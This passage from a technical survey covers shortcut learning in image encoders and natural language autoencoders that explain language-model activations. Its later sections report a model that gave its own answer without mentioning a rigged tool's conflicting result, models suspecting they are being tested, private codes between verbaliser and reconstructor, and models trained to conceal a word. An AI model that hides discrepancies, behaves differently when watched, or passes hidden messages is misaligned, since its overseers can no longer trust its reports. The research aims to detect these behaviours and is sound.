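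Combining the collections had created a shortcut, because every positive image came from GitHub. A classifier that called all GitHub images positive and all NIH images negative would be right on 94% of the training images. On the test images, it would reach a balanced accuracy of 82% without detecting any disease, which makes 88.6% much less impressive.

### Tracing a similarity back to the pixels

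The error counts show that the source matters, but not which part of an image reveals it. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for that part using BiLRP, which explains why an encoder gives two images similar vectors. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. BiLRP needs no downstream task and no record of where the images came from.

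BiLRP measures the similarity of images *x* and *x*′ by the dot product of their vectors, *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*′), and divides that similarity among pairs of input features, one from each image. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, *h* = 3*t* + *l*, where *t* is the amount of printed text on an X-ray and *l* is the amount of shadow on the lungs. One X-ray has *t* = 1 and *l* = 1, so *h* = 4. Another has *t* = 1 and *l* = 2, so *h* = 5, and the similarity is 4 × 5 = 20. Text contributes 3/4 of the first *h* and 3/5 of the second, so the text–text pair receives 3/4 × 3/5 × 20 = 9. The two mixed pairs receive 6 and 3, and the lung–lung pair receives only 2.

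A deep network needs one such division per layer. BiLRP starts at the representation and works back to the pixels. Let *R*<sub>*kk*′</sub> be the share of the similarity, called relevance, that belongs to neuron *k* in the first image and neuron *k*′ in the second. Let *z*<sub>*jk*</sub> be the amount that neuron *j* in the layer below contributes to neuron *k*, which is roughly its activation times the connecting weight, and *z*′<sub>*j*′*k*′</sub> the same for the second image. Then

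$$R_{jj'}=\sum_{k,k'}\frac{z_{jk}\,z'_{j'k'}}{\sum_{i,i'}z_{ik}\,z'_{i'k'}}\,R_{kk'}$$

A pair of neurons receives a large share if both contribute strongly to relevant neurons. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so Kauffmann and colleagues sum the results over patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most.

For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the lines connected text-like annotations on the two images instead of the lungs. According to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. Kauffmann and colleagues then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, the one-image version of the method, to the classifier. The classifier treated annotations in the upper right corner of the NIH images as evidence against COVID-19. The negative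 GitHub images had different annotations, so the classifier often classified them as positive.

This account fits the pattern of errors well. Erasing the annotations and rerunning the classifier would test it directly, but Kauffmann and colleagues report neither that test nor a repair of PubMedCLIP. The diagnosis therefore depends largely on whether BiLRP is faithful.

Eberle and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks without bias terms, the relevance scores of all the pairs sum exactly to the similarity. This doesn't show that each pair gets the right share, because BiLRP has a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and changing it alters the shares but not the total. To choose between the possible shares, they trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP's explanations were closer to the actual matches than those of three simpler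 methods. But this test relies on the doubtful assumption that systems with the same outputs reason in the same way.

Testing a prediction based on an explanation gives better evidence for it. BiLRP showed that similarity at the last layer of an image classifier depended on a few details of a face, such as the eyes or nose, while similarity at a middle layer depended on more of the face. From this, Eberle and colleagues predicted that the last layer would be worse for identifying people. On a dataset of 605 people, a classifier using the middle layer was right 62% of the time, compared with 19% for one using the last layer.

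### Different encoders, different shortcuts

Kauffmann and colleagues next examined three general-purpose encoders: CLIP, SimCLR, and Barlow Twins, which, like SimCLR, learns by matching altered views of the same picture. They compared these with a network of similar design trained on labels. The downstream tasks were to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish.

For two photographs of garbage trucks, BiLRP attributed CLIP's similarity score partly to a logo in the lower left corner, but attributed the SimCLR and Barlow Twins scores to the trucks. This difference is evidence that BiLRP's explanations depend on the encoder as well as the image, whereas some heatmap methods outline conspicuous shapes even in networks with random weights. On fish photographs, all three encoders responded to the people holding the fish, with CLIP focusing on faces and the other two on bodies.

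To test whether this affected classification, the team inserted a similar logo into all 400 test photographs of trucks. For fish, they kept only the photographs with people and reweighted the classes, so that a person in the picture no longer indicated a particular kind of fish.

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
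| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck result is convincing because only the logo changed. With the logo, CLIP's classifier made 78 errors, and in 43 of them it called another vehicle a garbage truck. For the other encoders, fewer than 15% of the errors were of this kind.

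The fish result is weaker because accuracy also fell on photographs without people, even for the network trained on labels, so part of each drop must come from the change of test set. SimCLR was equally accurate with and without people, and only Barlow Twins was clearly less accurate with them. The kinds of error are more informative. On photographs with people, SimCLR and Barlow Twins predicted one of the six fish that people most often hold in the original data in over 70% of their errors, compared with 55% for the network trained on labels.

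### How much the training objective explains

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts arise more from how the encoders learn than from the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match two crops of the same picture. A person in the middle of the picture is likely to appear in both, so the encoder can match the crops without representing the fish. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and printed words and faces help with that. On this view, more photographs of the same sort would not help, because the training task would still reward the same features.

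The mechanism is plausible and resembles SimCLR's colour shortcut, but the comparison between encoders doesn't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data. CLIP learned from captioned internet pictures, while SimCLR learned from ImageNet, so CLIP's sensitivity to logos could come from matching captions, from training data with more text, or from both. The comparison with the network trained on labels is also confounded, because its labels included the fish it later had to distinguish.

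An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), controls the data better by training three kinds of defect detector on the same product photographs. The detectors often detected defects from the wrong parts of the image. One responded more to wood grain than to the small holes in the wood. Another overlooked a large contamination in the middle of a bottle and reacted to fine details near its edge. Since the photographs were the same, the differences must come from the detectors, although one also used a network trained on other images.

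Evidence from pathology suggests that data also matters. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the amount of training data correlated with robustness to hospital differences (0.69) across the 20 tissue encoders that Kömen and colleagues tested. Encoders trained on more data also differ in other ways, so this correlation does not prove that more data improves robustness. To settle the question, researchers would have to train encoders with several objectives on one dataset and with one objective on several datasets.

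A shortcut causes errors downstream only if it also helps predict the labels in the downstream training data. The truck classifier used the logo because the garbage trucks in its training data often had one. Kauffmann and colleagues say only that the objective plays an important role in addition to the data when they present their results. That claim is better supported than their later conclusion that the data matters less.

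### Removing the parts that respond to text

To repair CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues took one of its early layers and removed the feature maps that responded most to text. A feature map is a grid of one filter's activations at every position in the image. They then built the truck classifier on the changed encoder.

| Maps removed | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
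| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing one map recovered most of the loss, and removing five recovered all of it. The main results are for five maps, which was the best setting on these same test photographs. Removing ten worked almost as well, so the choice makes little difference.

The recovery supports the diagnosis that the logo influenced the classifier through the removed maps. The evidence would be stronger if the reported results included a control that removed five maps at random, much as Elazar and colleagues removed random directions from BERT. The results also don't show that the maps respond specifically to text. Filters in early layers usually detect simple patterns such as strokes and edges, which also occur in radiator grilles and fences. Removing twenty maps eliminated the logo's effect but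 lowered accuracy on the original photographs by nearly four points, so the encoder had lost something that the truck classifier needed.

The test on trucks would not reveal damage to other tasks. After the repair, CLIP may be worse at sorting photographs of shop signs or food packaging, which requires the text. Before replacing a shared encoder, an engineer would have to retest it on the tasks that depend on it, especially those where the removed cue is useful.

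Pruning also cannot add features that an encoder failed to learn. If SimCLR represents the person strongly and the fish weakly, pruning the person features leaves a weak representation of the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues report no repair for this case. An engineer might have to train the encoder further on a task that rewards representing the fish.

### Blurring the input

Another possible repair is to filter the model's input. Kauffmann and colleagues tried this on product photographs from MVTec-AD, a public industrial-inspection dataset. The model was D2Neighbors, a simple detector that compares each new photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of defect-free products and flags the product as defective if its photograph is too far from the nearest ones. They kept the five of fifteen product types on which the detector's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above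 or close to 0.9.

To see what raised the detector's scores, they rewrote the difference between two photographs as a sum of wave patterns *v*<sub>*k*</sub>, from broad gradients to fine detail. For a new photograph *x* and a stored one *u*,

$$\lVert x-u\rVert^2=\sum_k\big(v_k\cdot(x-u)\big)^2$$

so each pattern's contribution to the distance is exact, and needs no rule for dividing relevance between layers. Much of the score came from the defects, but some came from fine detail that had nothing to do with them, such as wood grain or the individual bristles of a toothbrush.

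This suggested that the detector would fail if the fine detail disappeared. The team tested this by changing how the software shrinks the photographs. The original method picked pixels from the large image, which leaves jagged noise. The new one smoothed the image first, which most people would consider an improvement. F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the detector missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%. Without the noise, every photograph was closer to the stored ones, so many defective products no longer reached the threshold. The F1 of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

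They then blurred the input in both training and use. With the new shrinking method, F1 rose to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore.

This recovery is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it seems, because a blur makes the outputs of the two shrinking methods nearly the same and so would protect almost any detector against this particular change. Lowering the threshold might also have recovered some of the missed defects. With the original shrinking method, the blur still raised F1 from 0.92 to 0.94 for D2Neighbors and to 0.97 for PatchCore. These results are better evidence that fine detail was a distraction, because the blur had no mismatch to correct.

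A blur can also hide fine defects, such as hairline cracks. D2Neighbors did no worse with the blur on any of the five product types, and it did better on toothbrushes, where some defects are thin bent bristles. But the blur lowered PatchCore's F1 on wood from 0.98 to 0.95 with the original shrinking method, and from 0.96 to 0.95 with the new one. The team had chosen these five types because a detector based on raw pixels did well on them, so the results may not carry over to the other ten. In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues had tried a repair that removes nothing from the image by averaging the scores of their three detectors. The average was less accurate than the best single detector, but its heatmaps agreed better with the marked defects.

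### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Tissue encoders have a shortcut that is harder to remove because visual traces of the hospital are spread over the whole image. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten encoders on 2,000 small images from five hospitals and five cancer types. A linear probe on the vectors of one encoder, Phikon-v2, identified the hospital with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

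They also measured whether cancer type or hospital has more influence on how the representation is organised. For each image, they took the 50 images with the most similar vectors and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. Only one encoder, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had a ratio of 0.74.

To connect this with errors, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives an image the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When it is wrong, the neighbours with the wrong label directly cause the error. They restricted this analysis to two cancer types for which all five hospitals had supplied images, so if the hospital did not matter, about a fifth of such neighbours would come from the image's own hospital. For Phikon-v2, the closest neighbour with the wrong label came from the same hospital as the image in more than 95%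 of cases. Unlike a heatmap, this explanation requires no approximation, because the classifier chooses a label only by counting the neighbours' labels.

Kömen and colleagues later introduced a robustness index that counts only neighbours sharing either the class or the hospital, but not both. If *SO* is the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital and *OS* the number with another class from the same hospital, the index is *SO*/(*SO* + *OS*). It is 1 if all the counted neighbours share the class and 0 if they all share the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* gives their scores as 0.463 to 0.877, and notes that standardising the stain colours and correcting the vectors still left accuracy lower across hospitals.

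Contrastive training, which SimCLR uses, can also make an encoder less sensitive to a chosen difference between images. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applies it to a public collection of 91 images of the same tissue samples, one for each combination of 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. The images are aligned so that each of 16,278 locations appears in all of them. Given a location in one image, the encoder has to find the same location among 900 candidates from an image with a different scanner or stain. All 900 candidates share one scanner and one stain, so neither helps identify the match.

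The robustness index rose for all seven encoders tested, including from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2. The researchers also used this index to decide when to stop training, so the gain is probably overstated. Other results are independent of that choice. On 38 classification tasks from a separate collection, average AUROC rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038. But for four of the seven, confidence became a worse guide to accuracy. On one set of tasks from TCGA, a large American cancer archive, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five points on average.

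In TCGA, each code for a contributing site belongs to a single type of cancer, so a site's signature can reveal the diagnosis. The lower scores could mean that the encoders lost this shortcut or that they lost useful biology, and the researchers say their experiments cannot distinguish the two. Accuracy changed by only −1.5 to +0.9 points on a part of TCGA balanced so that the hospital does not predict the class, which favours the first explanation. But training may still have taught the encoders to ignore some real biological differences, because it matched images with different stains from neighbouring slices of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells.

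### Repairing the encoder or each classifier

Kauffmann and colleagues favour repairing the encoder, because otherwise every new classifier needs its own repair. Results from pathology partly support them. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 encoders by robustness on three benchmarks and found nearly the same order each time, with a correlation of about 0.90. If robustness depended mostly on the dataset, the order would vary more.

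The case for removing a shortcut from the encoder is weaker when other tasks need the same feature. A scanner's signature is irrelevant to almost any diagnosis, so removing it makes sense. But many users of CLIP need it to represent text and people. If a truck classifier relies on logos, it is safer to add training photographs in which other trucks have logos too, because this leaves the encoder unchanged for everyone else.

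An engineer can also put the repair between the encoder and the classifier. ScanGen, a 2025 method for lung cancer, keeps the encoder frozen and trains a small network on the encoder's output vectors, using the same specimens scanned on six machines. The network learns to predict one mutation and to give the same result for a specimen regardless of the scanner. Because the encoder doesn't change, the repair has no effect on other tasks. Corrections made at this stage can fail, as ComBat did in most of the combinations that Carretero and colleagues tested.

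Repairing the encoder also changes the vector of every image, so users have to recompute their stored vectors, retrain their classifiers and, in medicine, validate them again. They need to know which differences the repair suppressed. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports on ten repaired encoders, two of them publicly released, but as of September 2026 it did not describe the training data or the objective. A hospital that adopted one of them would have to test for itself whether the repair had removed anything it needed.

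## Explaining a language model's activations in words

An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on logos can test this directly, but it is harder to know where to start when a language model does something unexpected, such as answering an English question in Russian. A sparse autoencoder gives a list of active directions, each with a label that needs checking. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that instead describes an activation in a few paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the tool was used to trace the Russian answers to the model's training data. But many of the details in the tool's descriptions are false, and nothing in its training requires them to be true.

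### Training by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder needs three copies of a language model, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. The target is the model under study, and its weights stay fixed. The verbaliser receives one activation *h* from the target, in a place where its prompt would normally have a word, and writes an explanation *z*. The reconstructor reads only *z* and tries to produce *h* again. Here *h* is the whole vector at one layer and one token (a word or word fragment), scaled to length 1. Training makes the average squared error small:

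$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always answering *h̄* gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

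The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning because no gradient can pass back to it through written text. It writes explanations, and training makes those that lead to a small reconstruction error more likely.

Fresh copies of a language model cannot do this, because they weren't trained to take an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave the verbaliser and the reconstructor a warm start, using descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. It read snippets of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" to continue them. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Because Claude Opus 4.5 had only the text and not the activations, its descriptions were guesses, which the verbaliser initially learned to imitate. FVE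 was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of the joint training.

### Why the loss does not reward faithfulness

Suppose a target model's activations differ only in whether a passage is about dogs or ships, and the verbaliser writes "a passage about cheese" for dogs and "a passage about tax law" for ships. The reconstructor learns which activation goes with which phrase, so the reconstruction error falls to zero although every explanation is false. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that consistently relabelling all explanations leaves every reconstruction score unchanged if the reconstructor undoes the relabelling, but a person who takes the words at face value reads different claims.

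Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that the reconstruction test measures whether an explanation has enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. A passport number, for instance, identifies its holder without describing them. The verbaliser can also add false details without increasing the loss, as long as the reconstructor ignores them. If the reconstructor ignores dates, the verbaliser can add "written in 1987" to any explanation.

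Some true explanations earn the verbaliser no reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the lowest achievable error for an explanation *z* is 2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖, where μ(*z*) is the average of the activations that *z* could describe. For example, if the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are equally likely, their average is zero, so the lowest error without any explanation is 2. An explanation that correctly narrows them down to the horizontal pair rules out half of the possibilities. But the average of that pair is also zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser gets no reward.

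Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not require readable text. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from it keep the explanations in English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE rose.

A good reconstruction may also miss what matters for the model's behaviour, because a small part of a vector can determine the output. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that reconstructing activations better does not necessarily reproduce behaviour better. Measures based on variance have the same problem elsewhere.

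### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The explanations already referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne", so the word does not seem to have been the trigger.

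Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted the languages named in the explanations for five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Mentions of the language the model would answer in appeared well before the answer, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbaliser was not simply prone to naming foreign languages.

The explanations suggested that the model persistently represented the user's real first language as something other than English. This pointed to a fault in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer a user's native language from faint signs and answer in it. The team later found such pairs.

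This discovery supports the hypothesis about the data more than it supports the explanations. An engineer might have suspected mismatched pairs from the foreign answers alone, and retraining without the pairs would directly test whether they caused the switching. Still, the explanations led to a hypothesis specific enough to check by searching the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to think of a question that would have led them to this hypothesis, because nobody knew to ask about the user's native language.

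In the other case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that result. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

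They checked the account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly the features of a sparse autoencoder affect a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the problem. Both this early result and the tool's output influenced the final answer, but the early result had more influence. The graph is good evidence for the early calculation because it doesn't rely on the verbaliser, but it doesn't settle whether the model was being deceptive.

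Debugging often involves comparing versions of a model, and training a new autoencoder for each would take a lot of compute. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that one autoencoder also worked on lightly finetuned versions of its target, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model. They then subtracted the original model's activations from those of versions trained to conceal a word. The autoencoder's description of the difference revealed the word for most of these models.

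### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check the claims in each explanation against that text. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

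Claims that recurred in the explanations for several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the team looks for themes and gives more weight to repeated claims. But this repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent explanations, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbaliser can make the same mistake about each.

Deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one on average. The difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.

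Lek and colleagues used their own method to test the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations had no support in the text or contradicted it. For example, one source sentence says the performer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

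These explanations were nevertheless informative. A language model that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. This task depends more on knowing the passage's subject and style than on having the correct names.

### Whether training makes the claims worse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and false claims became more common on all three. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index of confabulation, but the index also counts writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the writing got worse, so only the rise in false claims contradicts their results.

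The same trend appeared in another experiment, on Qwen2.5-7B. The share of claims that were true of the text fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

Model size could explain the disagreement, because the open models are all probably much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6. How claims were counted may also matter. Anthropic counted only claims that its judge could check against the text, whereas Lek and colleagues counted every unsupported claim, which may include guesses about how the text continues. The training set-up clearly has some effect. With the same Qwen model and judge, 93% of claims failed in Anthropic's released version and 84% in the version Lek and colleagues trained. Outside researchers cannot rerun the comparison on Claude because its weights are not public.

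The experiment on Qwen, which Denamganaï also cites, mainly tested how much the warm start matters. The experimenters first added a sentence to every starting description saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed it within 100 steps, since a sentence that never changes cannot help tell activations apart. They then asked Claude for starting descriptions that were related to the text but false. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 from a normal warm start, although only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text.

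One reason for this result is that Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and the part of an explanation about the last token contributes most to the reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on that part of the descriptions reached an FVE of 0.67. An explanation can therefore have a high FVE even if only a small part of it is true and the rest is invented. This also means that the truth of the other claims depends heavily on what Claude guessed at the start.

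Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, Flow-NLA. The reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. In the example with four activations, suppose the noisy copy lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). An explanation that narrows the possibilities to the horizontal pair now rules out (0, 1), so it lowers the error and earns a reward. On all three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in false claims. It still rewards false statements that help to predict the activation.

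### The gist without the facts

Deleting a claim shows whether the reconstructor needs it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a stricter test, which replaces one claim at a time with a false or different one, such as another name or date, and measures how far the reconstruction score drops. A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made by Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen were grounded. The explanations as a whole scored 0.84, on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect reconstruction is 1.

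The 2% figure is a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive. In a related check, reconstruction detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test of single claims had the same miss rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small.

Dingeto also altered whole explanations to find out which parts the score depends on.

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
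|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Hide function words such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

The score changes little when an explanation is reworded but drops when its subject matter is lost. Together with the test of single claims, this suggests that the reconstructor relies on the gist and makes little use of specific facts. This is partly because the activation contains few of them. Linear probes recovered specific facts from a single activation about a third as well as they recovered the gist. A verbaliser that must write several paragraphs about such an activation will therefore invent much of the detail.

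### Hidden codes

A verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which words carry information that an ordinary reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so they concluded that there was little evidence of a code.

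Dingeto found codes in all five standard training runs on small, purpose-built models trained on artificial stories with known facts. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation placed her "at the market carrying a mirror" and still had a reconstruction score of 0.94. Changing the correct name, "Mia", lowered the score by 0.01, while changing "market" lowered it by 0.10 and changing "mirror" by 0.11, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words.

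To confirm that the convention was private, Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbaliser's explanations. The share of grounded claims in the coded positions then fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded. If the second reconstructor had just been worse, fewer true claims would have been grounded too.

The two findings are compatible. Dingeto's models were tiny, their stories came from templates, and each fact had at most 20 possible values, which makes it easy for two networks to converge on a shared code. Anthropic's verbalisers begin as capable language models, and training penalises them for drifting from their starting descriptions. On the released autoencoder for Qwen, Dingeto's own paraphrases did little damage.

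However, paraphrasing can miss a code like the one in the story about Mia. A careful paraphrase of "at the market carrying a mirror" still mentions a market and a mirror, so a reconstructor that decodes "mirror" as "compass" would work as before. Replacing the reconstructor with another is a better test. Denamganaï did this for two of Anthropic's released autoencoders. For Qwen, a reconstructor from a different model family recognised true descriptions at least as well as the original. For Gemma, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which indicates a partly private convention.

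Dingeto addresses this by training the target model itself so that a linear probe can read chosen facts from its activations. On the artificial stories, this removed the codes, and a new verbaliser stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that were true rose from about 6% to 44–46%. But the method works only for facts chosen in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without it. The method also guarantees only that the model stores the facts, not that it uses them.

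### Claims that the input cannot settle

Anyone can check an explanation's claims about the input by reading the input. The claims that are valuable for debugging describe the model's own processing, such as a plan or a suspicion, and are much harder to check.

One method is to edit the explanation. Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made the related words match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two outputs. They then changed the model's activation at that token to

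$$h' = h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, although it did in Claude Haiku 3.5.

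The change might have made the word "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model was planning. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit did not insert any particular answer. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting direction at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random direction. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

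Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model, but adding a "penalty" direction could change the answer even if the activation had never encoded a reward. A useful control would be to edit a claim known to be false in the same explanation. If that edit worked equally well, successful edits would not help identify which claims are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested claims about suspicion differently. Explanations sometimes indicated that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, although the model never said so. Anthropic gives a rate of 26% on the SWE-bench Verified coding problems, against less than 1% in real conversations. Nobody can observe the model's belief, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. The rate tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed the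 activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. This supports using the rate to compare tests, but not to estimate how often the model is suspicious. In one test, the explanations showed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did.

Denamganaï tested whether explanations reveal that a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer, which can be checked by running the model again without the hint. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions under both conditions. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and a judge who read them could recover little about its role. The verbaliser therefore failed to report information that was present in the activation and would have mattered to an engineer. Autoencoders for larger models may do better,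 as the language-switching case suggests.

The same work tested how well a language model could use the explanations to tell a true account of a conversation from false ones that differ in one or two claims. Scores run from 0% for chance, measured by shuffling the explanations between conversations, to 100% for a perfect ranking. The judging model scored 12% with the explanations for Qwen and about 25% with those for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it was given the conversation itself. Explanations were much better at showing which conversation an account belonged to, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen. They therefore help an engineer find the right subject, but not choose between two similar diagnoses.

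### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a finetuned copy of the target model that receives an activation together with a question, such as "What language is this text in?" Denamganaï describes how one version works. The prompt has a placeholder token, and after the second layer the activation *h* is added to the vector *r* at that position, scaled to the same length:

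$$r' = r+\lVert r\rVert\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The model then answers in the usual way. It learns from questions with known answers, for example about instructions in a hidden prompt or about the words before and after the activation.

This training rewards correct answers, at least on the kinds of questions it includes. An engineer can also ask about a specific suspicion instead of hoping that a general description will mention it. But the question itself can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can guess "yes" because the question sounds like a hint, whereas an unprompted explanation that mentions Russian had no such cue. The oracle can also infer the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, as any reader could, without reporting anything about the model's processing.

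Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles by training them on questions and answers. These oracles did better than ones with no earlier training in reading activations, but earlier training to reproduce the preceding words, which takes less compute, often worked about as well. Rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. The oracles also produced confident but made-up answers, which the researchers found harder to recognise than made-up claims in unprompted explanations.

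Answers from an oracle brought the judge's score to 19% in Denamganaï's comparison of true and false accounts. This probably understates what oracles can do, because the oracle always received the same general request and never a question about the disputed claim. The oracle did little better than the autoencoders on the hint.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is a simpler method that doesn't use a model to write text, so it cannot invent an explanation. The last step of a language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix *W*<sub>*U*</sub>, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This works reasonably well in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the model represents information differently.

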